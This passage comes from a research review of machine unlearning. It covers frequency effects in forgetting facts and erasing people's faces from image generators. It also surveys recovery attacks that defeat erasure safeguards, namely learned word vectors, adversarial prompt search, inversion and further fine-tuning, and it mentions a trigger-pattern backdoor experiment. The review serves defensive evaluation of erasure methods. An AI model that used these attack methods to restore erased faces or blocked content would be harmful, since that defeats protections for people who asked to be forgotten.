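In every row, editing the group of facts that was easier to erase also did more damage to the model's other knowledge. Edits that erased popular facts removed much of that knowledge too, while edits that failed to erase them hardly affected it.

It is hard to attribute the damage to popularity itself, because the edits that did more damage also removed more of their targets. A fair comparison would adjust the strength of the edits until rare and popular facts were forgotten equally, then compare the damage. None of these studies does this systematically, but the UNLamb results for gradient difference on 15 percent of the facts allow a rough check. At a learning rate of 0.00002, erasing rare facts removed 42 percent of the score on those facts and 22 percent of the score on other facts. For popular facts, the figures were 79 percent and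 43 percent. The ratio of damage to forgetting was therefore almost the same, at 0.53 for rare facts and 0.55 for popular ones. With gradient ascent on the 10 percent sets, the ratio was about twice as high for popular facts, although it may rise as an edit removes more of its target, regardless of popularity.

How hard a fact is to erase seems to depend on how the model learned it. Popular facts were mostly harder to erase in the released LLaMA, as were high-count facts in OLMo, which had no special training on the test questions. After fine-tuning on the benchmark, the order often reversed. Fine-tuning shows the model every fact equally often and in the same form as the later test, which blurs the difference in frequency under study. The OLMo experiments and the released LLaMA are therefore better evidence about what a model learns from the web.

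When someone wants to be forgotten, a mild edit leaves any resistant fact about them in the model, but an edit strong enough to remove that fact may also damage facts about other people.

### A test on real people

Most of these facts are not about people. In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) come closer to the question by unlearning Elon Musk and several other entities from technology, tennis and acting. They ranked entities by popularity, which they measured by combining page views, references and article length, and chose from the top and bottom tenths.

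Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. After being trained with NPO to forget a person, it was given a description of them without their name and had to pick another fact about them from a list. The model named the person in its reasoning in 74 to 92 percent of cases for popular people, depending on the field, and never for little-known people. Even so, it chose the right fact 60 to 90 percent of the time for little-known people and 37 to 79 percent of the time for popular ones.

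By that second measure, little-known entities were no easier to forget. Maharjan and Liu consider their case the greater privacy risk, because a filter that looks for the name would miss the leak. But the evidence is limited. They tested only representative entities, and the scores for the little-known ones, 90, 60 and 62.5 percent, could come from tests of as few as ten, five and eight questions. Musk is also the only entity for which they report how often the name appeared before unlearning. If the original model never wrote the other names either, their absence afterwards doesn't show forgetting, just as a made-up face doesn't show that an image generator has forgotten a stranger.

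### From facts to faces

The tests differ in what the model had to forget and in how the researchers measured frequency, and both differences matter for erasing people from image generators.

| Test | What the model had to forget | Measure of frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, GPT-2 | Details of invented people | Copies set by the researchers |
| Krishnan and colleagues, OLMo | Capitals, authors of books, mixed facts | Counts from the training data |
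| UNLamb | Mixed facts | Page views |
| DUET | Mainly facts about cities | Wikipedia links |
| ShadowBench | Musk and others in technology, tennis and acting | Popularity score |

Only the GPT-2 experiment studies people whose number of appearances in the training text is known, and those people are invented. Hubble could provide a larger version of this experiment. Wei and colleagues inserted each invented biography between 0 and 256 times into the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. So far they have tested unlearning only on biographies with 256 copies, and none of the three methods removed the chosen people without also harming the model's knowledge of others with as many copies. Running the same methods on people with 16 or 64 copies would test the effect of frequency directly.

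The GPT-2 experiment also covers only part of the frequency range that matters for faces. The model had learned even the low-count people well, so they correspond to people whom a generator can already draw. This is like comparing an actor who has 5,000 pictures with one who has 50,000, and it doesn't show what would happen with someone who has 50 pictures and whose likeness the generator hasn't learned. UNLamb's rare facts have a different limitation, since the model had only just learned most of them.

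Frequency may work differently in language models and image models. In Hubble, text repeated the same number of times was memorized less well when the training text was five times as long. The imitation threshold for celebrities, by contrast, was almost the same in the smallest and largest image datasets tested. A count that isn't adjusted for dataset size might therefore be a reasonable measure for faces but a poor one for facts.

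The editing methods also differ, since gradient ascent has no stopping point while ESD and UCE aim at fixed targets. The collapses in UNLamb and DUET are therefore weak evidence that erasing a very famous face would ruin an image generator. Ordinary image generators also don't write out their reasoning, so the way Musk's name came back in Qwen has no direct counterpart in them.

The gap between answering and completing is more likely to carry over to image generators, because there too testers can reach the information by a route that the training didn't target. Krishnan and colleagues trained the model not to answer certain questions, then recovered the same details through the biographies. Erasure methods train a generator on a name, and testers can then try a film role or a description. If the result for invented employers also holds for faces, frequent and less frequent people would look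 equally erased when the prompt contains the name, but the frequent ones would reappear more often when it doesn't. The failures to erase Donald Trump when prompts left out his name fit this pattern, but results for one person aren't enough to confirm it.

A more direct check could use the ten politicians whom Verma and colleagues added to Stable Diffusion. Researchers could train a generator on 400 pictures of some politicians and 4,000 of others, confirm that it draws both groups recognisably, and erase each politician with the same method. They would then need to compare the two groups using both prompts that include the politician's name and prompts that omit it but produced the face equally well before the erasure.

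## Why repetition can make forgetting harder or easier

Facts that appeared often in the training data were harder to unlearn in some language models but not in others. Several mechanisms could explain the difference, and they lead to different predictions about faces, but the experiments on frequency don't show which mechanisms are at work.

### A slow start for well-learned facts

Gradient ascent trains a model to make a correct answer less likely, and it starts most slowly where the model is most confident. A language model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

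$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the correct token $y$, the gradient-ascent loss is $\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \ne y)$$

The push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 minus that token's probability. A fact whose correct token has a probability of 0.99 starts with a push of 0.01, and one at 0.60 starts with 0.40. The model would normally answer both correctly, so two groups of facts can have the same accuracy before unlearning and still start with very different pushes.

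A model with only two possible answers, whose scores can move freely, shows how much this could matter. If the steps are small, the number needed to bring the correct answer down to 0.50 is proportional to

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_0 + e^{s_0} - 1\right), \qquad s_0 = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability. From 0.99, this takes about 113 times as many steps as from 0.60, and nine-tenths of them only bring the probability down to 0.90. After that the push grows quickly, and it stays close to its maximum even when the model has almost stopped giving the answer. A slow start followed by a runaway might explain why doubling the learning rate turned a weak edit into a collapse in UNLamb.

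Yang (2025), in *CE-U*, proposes a loss that reverses this pattern. It takes the model's current output, sets the correct token's score to minus infinity, and trains the model towards the probabilities that result. The push on the correct token then equals its probability:

| Probability of the correct token | Push under gradient ascent | Push under CE-U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
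| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Yang didn't vary frequency, but comparing the two losses on frequent and rare facts could test the explanation. If frequent facts survive unlearning because of the slow start, the gap between them and rare facts should shrink under CE-U.

The closest existing test used a different kind of language model, one that fills in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, Garber and Tirer (2026) trained such a model, LLaDA-8B, on facts about invented authors and then tried to remove some of them. An existing method, MDU, pulls the model's prediction $q$ towards $p$, the prediction the original model makes without seeing the question. It does this by minimising $\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$, a measure of the difference between them, whose gradient nearly vanishes when $q$ puts almost all its probability on one token.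 Reversing the order to $\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ gives the gradient $q - p$, which stays large.

Before unlearning, the model gave the correct token a probability above 0.99 at 77.2 percent of the 7,211 positions tested. After nine passes through the data, 18.8 percent were still above 0.99 with the original loss, but only 0.9 percent with the reversed one. Since all other settings were the same, this is good evidence that a vanishing gradient can protect confident predictions from unlearning. Both losses have the same ideal solution, so the theory alone predicts only that the original loss will take longer to reach it, but the difference had stopped shrinking by the sixth pass. Garber and Tirer suspect that the complicated shape of the model's loss is responsible.

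*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes similarly weak gradients in another method, which penalizes the correct token's probability. The paper proposes penalizing the gap between the correct token's score and the scores of competing tokens instead, because this gap keeps growing as the correct token becomes more dominant.

None of this shows that the slow start causes the frequency effect. The slow start is consistent with the OLMo results, where training had presumably made the model more confident about frequent facts, but it fits the fine-tuned LLaMA results less well. That model answered rare and popular facts almost perfectly before unlearning, yet gradient ascent removed the popular ones more thoroughly. The optimiser also matters. AdamW, which Yang used, divides each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients, which cancels much of the slow start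 if every fact in a run starts at 0.99. Krishnan and colleagues unlearned OLMo's frequent and rare facts separately, so such an optimiser would have reduced the difference between them.

For faces, the argument mostly doesn't carry over. ESD uses a squared error instead of the logarithm of a probability. At the start of an edit, the distance between the model's prediction and its target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{target}} = (1+\eta)(\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{none}})$$

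The push grows with this distance, so a face that the name strongly evokes gets a larger initial push than one it barely evokes. UCE solves for its new weights directly, so it has no starting phase. If famous faces are harder to erase with these methods, the cause must be something else. Autoregressive image generators could behave more like language models, since they typically choose each piece of a picture from a list of probabilities.

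### Many routes to the same knowledge

A frequent fact also tends to appear in many contexts, and each may give the model another way to reach it. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses Stephen King's year of birth as an example of a fact that people can express in many forms. Unlearning methods usually train on one form, such as a question with its answer, and the effect often fails to carry over to others. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar failures across languages, and in chains of reasoning where removing one intermediate fact leaves the rest of the chain.

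Even a single question can have more than one route to the answer. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) considers what happens when unlearning lowers the score of one word, $t$, and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. The runner-up, $s$, then rises to

$$p'_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

as the probability of $t$ approaches zero. If the correct word had a probability of 0.90 and a synonym had 0.08, the synonym ends up with 0.80, and the model still gives the answer in another word. Gradient ascent could make this worse. By the formula above, it raises each competing score in proportion to that word's current probability, so the synonym gains on less likely words.

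The number of routes could matter because each one is another chance for an edit to fail. If an edit blocks each route with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, someone with one route has a 5 percent chance of remaining reachable, and someone with 20 routes has a 64 percent chance. Real routes aren't independent, because one edit can block several related phrases at once, so the true increase is probably smaller.

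The experiment with invented people fits the extra-routes explanation better than the slow-start one. If a slow start were the cause, frequent facts should appear more often in answers to the questions used for unlearning, at least early on, and further training should close the gap. Extra routes should make a difference mainly on prompts that the edit didn't cover, however long the edit runs. Krishnan and colleagues saw the effect of frequency mainly when the model completed biographies.

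In an image generator, aliases and film roles should matter most if the edit changes only how the network responds to a name. They should matter less if the edit damages the features used to draw the face, because prompts with any of these names or roles rely on the same features. Comparing ESD-x, which edits only the cross-attention layers, with ESD-u could test this.

### Copies that stay behind

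A model can still learn deleted information from other data, most simply from duplicates, so even retraining fails to remove it if some duplicates stay in the training data. In *Data Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, to which they had added copies of some pictures. They then deleted 600 copies and retrained the model from scratch. It still classified 72.2 percent of the deleted pictures correctly, compared with 67.8 percent of pictures it had never seen. They attribute the difference mainly to the duplicates that remained.

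A gap of 4.4 points on 600 pictures is modest. The gap was 6.5 points with ResNet, a standard image network. But with the original network and 2,000 deleted pictures, accuracy was 67.8 percent on the deleted pictures and 68.0 percent on new ones, so the gap nearly disappeared.

Their other test gives clearer evidence. They put the same trigger pattern into the copies and the originals, and trained the model to assign any picture with that pattern to a chosen class. After they deleted the copies and retrained, the model still assigned 99.96 percent of the deleted pictures to that class, because it had learned the pattern again from the originals. Similarly, if a developer deletes half of someone's photographs, the model can still learn the same face from any that remain.

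Ye and colleagues suppressed the trigger by fine-tuning the model on random wrong labels for the deleted pictures. This cut the trigger's success rate on those pictures to about 1 percent, but the model's accuracy on new pictures fell to about 12 percent, hardly better than guessing.

The correct edit also depends on the remaining data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. In one case, a simple program learns a cut-off by storing the smallest positive example. For instance, a dataset with the positive examples 3, 5 and 9 produces a cut-off of 3, and so does one with 3, 8 and 9. If the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second, but a method that receives only the old cut-off and the deletion request can't determine which is correct.

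Their theorem extends this to other learners and shows that some can't support accurate forget-only deletion for every dataset, while others can only do so by storing more about their training data than ordinary learning requires. These results cover worst cases for simple learners, so they don't show how badly an image generator would do. But the same gap in information exists when someone asks a company to remove 100 photographs of a person. It may be impossible to tell from the model's weights whether the training data included another 1,000 photographs of that person, and the correct result depends on whether it did.

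### When the rare example is harder

Research on image classifiers seems to point the other way. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that most methods had more trouble with unusual pictures, which a model has to memorise one by one. They used a standard score for how much a model depends on one example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

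$A(D)$ stands for models trained on the full dataset $D$, $D \setminus i$ is the dataset without example $i$, and $f(x_i) = y_i$ means that the model labels the example correctly. If models label an example correctly 95 percent of the time when it is in their training data and 20 percent of the time when it isn't, the example's score is 0.75. An ordinary picture of a cat scores close to zero, because models can learn to label it from the other cat pictures.

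Zhao and colleagues unlearned three sets of 3,000 pictures, with the lowest scores, the highest scores and scores closest to 0.5. They then compared each edited model with one retrained without those pictures:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}})$$

Each $\Delta$ is the difference in accuracy between the two models on one set of pictures, so a perfect match scores 1. Most methods scored highest on the least memorised pictures, and even the unedited model did well on them. This follows from the definition, because if a retrained model would still label 99 percent of those pictures correctly, a model that labels all of them correctly needs almost no change to match it. The model would need to change much more on the highly memorised pictures if the retrained model would label only 10 percent of them correctly.

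"Harder" therefore means something different here than in the language-model experiments, which tested whether a fact survived. By that measure, the classifier results agree with the OLMo results. Several methods greatly reduced accuracy on the unusual pictures, but accuracy on the ordinary ones stayed high. When a method called SalUn made the model mislabel ordinary pictures, later unlearning of other pictures restored the correct labels. SalUn and another method that trains on wrong labels also reversed the main trend. They scored better on highly memorised pictures, because they made the model mislabel ordinary ones that a retrained model would label correctly.

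In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (2024), Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues trained a translation model on sets of 512 sentence pairs that appeared once, 10 times or 100 times. They removed one set at a time with 16 steps of gradient ascent and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on that set. They conclude in an appendix that difficult examples, meaning those improbable to the model that hadn't trained on them, gave slightly better trade-offs between forgetting and translation quality when they were repeated more often.

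The paper attributes this to less "over-unlearning" in these examples, in which an edited model assigns a sentence an even lower probability than a model that never saw it. Frequent sentences started out better memorised, so 16 steps may have been less likely to overshoot. The result is also weak. It combines difficulty with repetition, and elsewhere the paper states that removing more memorised or more difficult examples does more damage.

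Removing random strings of ten characters hardly affected the model's ability to translate, but one pass didn't fully remove them. Ordinary sentences disappeared quickly, along with much of the model's ability to translate. Similar sentences from the training data also became less familiar to the model, while similar sentences from outside it hardly changed. If faces behave the same way, erasing an unusual-looking person might take longer but leave other people's likenesses intact.

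### People, copies and single photographs

Counting the person, the photograph and the individual file separately resolves much of the conflict. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes rare classes, unusual examples within a class, and errors. A person with 20 pictures is a rare class. A photograph of a famous actor in heavy prosthetics is an unusual example in a common class, and a picture of somebody else captioned with the actor's name is an error.

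The memorisation score measures dependence on one file, but a request to forget a person concerns a whole group of files, $G$. A version for people would be

$$\text{mem}(G) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[\text{likeness}] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus G)}[\text{likeness}]$$

where "likeness" means that the model draws the person recognisably from their name. This can be close to 1 even if the score for every single photograph is close to 0. In the experiment with ten new politicians, face similarity rose by about 0.07 with each doubling of the image count. At that rate, removing one of 400 pictures would lower it by roughly 0.0003, but removing all 400 should remove nearly the whole likeness.

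The table applies this reasoning to four hypothetical people. The entries are expectations, since nobody has run these deletions.

| Pictures in the training data | Delete one file and retrain | Delete every file and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 different photographs | Almost no change | The likeness disappears |
| 5,000 copies of one photograph | Almost no change | The model can no longer copy the photograph |
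| 5,000 photographs, one very unusual | Deleting the unusual one may remove a memorised copy | The likeness disappears |
| 20 different photographs | May remove a memorised copy | The name still produces a stranger |

A developer who mixes up these levels could make a bad decision. Zhao and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 by sorting pictures by memorisation score and treating each group differently. They left the least memorised pictures alone, and their combined score was 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best single method applied to everything. That makes sense if the aim is to match a retrained model one picture at a time. But if a developer applied the same rule separately to each of an actor's 5,000 photographs, every photograph would be left alone and the model would still draw the actor.

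### Predicting difficulty from inside the model

Frequency may be only a rough guide to how a model stores something, so some researchers look for signs of difficulty in the model itself. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, examine circuits, the connections between a model's components that contribute most to a particular answer. They first run trial unlearning to find examples that disappear easily and examples that resist. They then extract a typical circuit for each group and compare every other example with both:

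$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

Here $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the similarities of the example's circuit to the easy circuit and the hard circuit. An example with $s_E = 0.8$ and $s_H = 0.4$ scores 0.25, which puts it on the easy side.

In tests, the score predicted how hard it was to unlearn questions about invented authors. Averaged over four unlearning methods, effectiveness was 61.1 out of 100 on questions scored as easy, 57.8 on the benchmark's usual questions and 43.7 on questions scored as hard. Text length had almost no correlation with the score.

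Cheng and colleagues found that examples that were easy to forget relied heavily on a small set of connections in the early and middle layers. Hard examples used a more varied set, with more connections close to the output. This fits the idea that knowledge is harder to remove when there are many routes to it. It also resembles the finding that celebrities whose names affected more layers tended to keep more of their likeness after erasure. But the study didn't vary how often examples appeared in the training data, so it doesn't show that repetition spreads knowledge across more connections.

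The list of common word pairs hints that some people, as well as some single facts, may be harder to forget. The name of one invented author, Kalkidan Abera, appears 20 times in the hard set but isn't among the most common pairs in the easy set. The benchmark has 20 questions about each author, so a large share of the questions about Abera may have been hard, although the name can appear more than once in a question and its answer.

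Different measures of difficulty don't always agree. One score, Memory Removal Difficulty, measures how much an answer's probability changes after a small change to the model's weights. It had a correlation of −0.27 with the circuit score, so examples that scored as hard on one tended, if anything, to score as easier on the other. Zhao and colleagues found that entanglement also matters. All their methods did worse when the pictures to forget and the pictures to keep had similar internal representations. An actor with many lookalikes in the training data could therefore be harder to erase cleanly than an equally famous actor with a distinctive face.

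## Recovering a person after erasure

A recovery attack is an attempt to make an edited model draw the erased person again. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a detector recognises that person. Some attacks only search for a better prompt, while others start from a picture of the person or train the edited model further. An attacker who supplies more than a prompt can usually recover more of the person's face, but part of that face may then come from what the attacker supplied rather than the model.

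### Searching for an input that still works

Pham, Marshall and colleagues showed in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) that a model can still generate an erased concept after its name is blocked. They used textual inversion, which other researchers had developed to teach a generator a new subject. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vector of a made-up word until that word helps the model remove noise from pictures of the erased concept. The made-up word can then be used in prompts in place of the blocked name.

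Lu and colleagues ran this test on models from which they had erased ten kinds of object and three art styles. They also ran UnlearnDiffAtk, which looks for a string of tokens that makes the model produce the erased concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Name only | Learned word vector | Searched tokens | Unrelated concepts |
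|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

All six methods appear to erase the person when the prompt is their name. When the prompt uses a learned word instead, the methods' results differ sharply, and the two that best prevent recovery also do the most damage to the model's other outputs.

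An attacker's success at recovering a real person depends heavily on access to the model's weights. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five prompt searches on models from which Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or the singer Adam Lambert had been erased, with 50 test cases per person. After erasure with ESD, the three searches that don't use the weights succeeded at most 12 percent of the time, while the two that do, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time. After STEREO, which alternates between searching for working inputs and erasing them, all five scored zero for all three people, though zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

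A low recovery rate can also mean that the attack is weak. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the same team's next paper, reports that the three searches that don't use the weights produced a recognisable Taylor Swift only 38 to 56 percent of the time even on the unedited model. ESD's apparent resistance to these searches is therefore partly due to the searches themselves. Plain prompts with her name still produced her in 38 percent of ESD's pictures, more often than any of the three searches did on ESD.

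Good scores on ordinary prompts don't predict how well an edit resists a deliberate search for prompts that bring the person back. Farashah and colleagues found that GLoCE, which adds a small switchable module for each erased person, left the erased celebrities recognisable in 5.2 percent of pictures when it erased five or ten people. The rate for their own method, TEA, was less than 1 percent. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for such prompts, raised the rate to 38 percent for GLoCE but only 4 percent for TEA.

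TEA's advantage may come partly from the attack used. UnlearnDiffAtk works through the text encoder, the part TEA edits. AdvUnlearn also edits the text encoder. After it erased Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the style in 2 percent of attempts, while a learned word vector recovered it in 44 percent. A 4 percent recovery rate under one attack therefore doesn't rule out a higher rate under another.

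### Starting from a picture of the person

Lu and colleagues covered part of a picture of the erased concept and had the edited model fill the gap. A classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 percent of the results, compared with 78 percent for the unedited model. But the classifier was given the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied. For example, a photograph of Taylor Swift with only her chin covered is still recognisably her, whatever the model draws there.

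When only the filled area was scored for how well it matched the concept's name, the unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7, so the edits did weaken what the models could add. The Task Vector method had resisted learned words almost completely, at 6.2 percent, yet it filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

In another test, the unedited model ran the first few of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. When the unedited model ran five steps, the erased concept appeared in 42.7 percent of UCE's pictures and 3.2 percent of STEREO's. When it ran ten, the figures were 62.1 and 21.2 percent. The unedited model evidently contributed much of the concept in those five extra steps.

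This test might be more informative for faces, though Lu and colleagues didn't try it on people. Ten of 50 steps would take the picture from pure noise at step 1,000 to about step 800, long before a person's identity becomes clear at around step 400. If the edited model then turned it into a picture of the erased person, much of the likeness would have to come from that model.

The TINA+ attack starts from a complete picture and uses no text. With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture. Inversion works backwards from a picture to a starting noise that should produce it. Xiang and colleagues looked for such a noise in the edited model using an empty prompt, generated a picture from it and checked whether the GIPHY detector recognised the person.

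| Erased person | Method | Best prompt search | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | ESD | 98% | 96% |
| Elon Musk | ESD | 100% | 98% |
| Adam Lambert | ESD | 92% | 94% |
| Taylor Swift | STEREO | 0% | 94% |
| Elon Musk | STEREO | 0% | 46% |
| Adam Lambert | STEREO | 0% | 64% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that STEREO cuts the link between text and face but leaves visual knowledge of the face in the model. The results show that a model can score zero under every prompt search and still produce the face. It is less clear that the face came from the model.

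The attack's developers found a serious flaw in an earlier version when they ran it on a network with random weights. The network had never been trained on any pictures, so it contained no information about Taylor Swift. The attack still "recovered" her 88 percent of the time, and ordinary inversion did so 86 percent of the time.

This is possible because the starting noise has as many numbers as the compressed picture (16,384 in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so it can hold the picture itself. If a network predicts almost no noise, inversion just scales down the compressed picture's values and generation scales them back up.

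TINA+ adds a check for this. When a program adds noise to a compressed picture $z_0$ in the normal way, the expected squared length of the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_t \rVert^2 = \bar\alpha_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the compressed picture and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. A shrunken copy of the picture is much too short. TINA+ penalises paths that fall far below the expected length, and with this penalty, its success rate on the random network dropped to zero.

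VisualErase is a defence designed to counter this attack. The researchers took 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and made a copy of each with an invented face. They then trained the model to turn noisy versions of each original into its copy, both with and without a prompt. After this training, TINA+ succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, compared with 100 percent on the unedited model. UnlearnDiffAtk had the highest success rate of any attack, at 8 percent. Xiang and colleagues looked at all eight pictures that the detector counted as successes for three of the prompt searches, and none resembled Swift.

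In an experiment on Van Gogh's style, training only with prompts left the TINA+ attack with a 66 percent success rate, while training only with an empty prompt cut it to 2 percent. TINA+ also uses an empty prompt, so the defence works mainly because it trains on the condition that the attack uses. A natural next test would be an inversion with a neutral prompt such as "a portrait".

VisualErase's low rate doesn't prove that the model has lost Swift's face either. The model may have learned to recognise a noisy picture of her and redirect it, as the blocks for generators that accept photographs do. Testing inversion on the same model for other people would help. If it still works for them, the model treats Swift's face as a special case. If it fails for everyone, the edit has damaged something more general, although the model's scores on ordinary captions suggest that any damage is limited.

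### Training the edited model further

People often train a published model further on their own pictures. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found that this can accidentally bring back an erased person. After they erased Jennifer Aniston and other celebrities with MACE, the prompt "A portrait of Jennifer Aniston" no longer produced her. They then trained the model on pictures of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse, George Takei and Kristen Stewart, and the same prompt produced her again.

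They repeated this with seven methods and the 100 erased celebrities from MACE's test. The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised the erased people in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | After erasure | After further training on other celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| Scissorhands | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
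| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Training an edited model on new pictures brought back the likenesses of the 100 erased people, almost completely after ESD. None of the new pictures showed these people, so the likenesses must have come from the model's weights. This is the best evidence so far that an edited model still contains the erased faces.

The pictures were not entirely "unrelated", though. The training set had 25 generated pictures of each of the ten celebrities, made with the same five kinds of prompt that the test uses. The unedited model probably generated them, in which case the new training also taught the edited model to imitate the unedited one on prompts for celebrities. Training on real photographs of other subjects might undo less of the edit.

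With ESD, recovery increased sharply with the number of people erased at once, but the other six methods showed no such pattern. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, 20 steps of further training were enough to bring back some of the likenesses.

UCE hardly changed, even when the researchers retrained all of the model's weights, so by this test alone its erasure would look the most complete of the seven. The researchers suspect UCE resists retraining because it maps the name directly to a broader concept such as "a person". But in the tests on objects and styles, a learned word recovered the erased concept from UCE's models more often than from any other method's. UCE therefore seems to break the link to the name very durably while leaving much of the visual knowledge in place.

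Further training can also make an erased thing appear when nobody asks for it. In one example, a prompt for an airplane produced an automobile, which the researchers had erased. This happened with less than 1 percent of the prompts for every method. The researchers didn't report an equivalent test for people, which could check whether a prompt for one actor produces another actor who had asked for erasure.

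Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model, which predicts noise by multiplying the noisy input by a matrix $W$. Erasure sets $W$ to zero in the directions of the erased concept. They argue that further training changes $W$ in those directions again whenever the new data overlap with them, and that the weights can move furthest where the new data vary least.

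The simple model supports less than this. If $P$ is the projection onto the erased directions and $PW = 0$, the gradient $G$ of the training loss in those directions works out exactly as

$$PG = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the variance of the added noise. The new pictures don't appear in this formula. Any further training would move the weights in the erased directions, whether or not the new data overlapped with them. If the new data contain nothing in those directions, the model simply learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it, which is not the same as drawing the old face again. The experiments are therefore much stronger than the theory, and the reason why faces return remains open. One plausible account is that most edits are small changes layered over a network that can still draw the person, so training that improves celebrity portraits in general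 tends to wear the edit away.

### Making an erasure last

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to design an edit that survives later training. Their method, SHACE, finds the attention heads that ordinary further training hardly changes and leaves them out of the edit. They tested it by erasing guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style, then training the model to draw a particular dog from four pictures.

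Extra training on a dog can undo the erasure of guns. With ordinary prompts, the rate of gun images rose after this training from 2 to 24 percent for ESD, from 0 to 6 percent for SHACE and from 8 to 10 percent for UCE. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, the rate after the extra training was 51 percent for ESD, 48 percent for UCE and 16 percent for SHACE. SHACE also held up when the researchers replaced the dog with a person or a vase, and when they used two training techniques they had not used to choose the heads.

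It is less certain that choosing the right attention heads matters. When SHACE protected no heads, the rate with ordinary prompts rose from 0 to 34 percent. Protecting 30 random heads kept it at 4 percent, and so did protecting the 30 that the method ranked lowest. On this measure, protecting some heads helped a great deal, but it hardly mattered which. The chosen heads did better under UnlearnDiffAtk, where the rates after further training were 16 percent for the chosen heads, 42 percent for random ones and 38 percent for the lowest-ranked ones. But most of that gap existed before the further training, which raised the rates by 6, 8 and 10 points respectively. Most of the published rates are multiples of two points, which suggests about 50 pictures per test, so these increases differ by only one or two pictures.

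The main results for SHACE don't include any erased people, so it is unknown whether SHACE would have kept Jennifer Aniston from returning. Li and colleagues state that neither SHACE nor existing methods like it can guarantee anything if someone trains the model directly on the erased concept.

A person's return after direct training would be hard to interpret anyway, because the same procedure can teach a generator to draw someone it has never seen. What could reveal remaining knowledge is the speed of relearning. If $n_{\text{erased}}$ is the number of training steps that the edited model needs to draw the erased person recognisably, and $n_{\text{new}}$ is the number it needs for a comparable stranger, then

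$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{erased}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

If an edited model relearned Aniston in 50 steps but needed 400 to learn a stranger, its savings would be 0.875 (1 − 50/400), which would be good evidence that some of her likeness had survived. Savings near zero would suggest that little had survived in a form that training could use.

### What a recovered face proves

Whether recovery is evidence of memory depends on how often the attack would succeed if the model knew nothing about the person. A likelihood ratio expresses this:

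$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{likeness still in the model})}{P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{likeness absent})}$$

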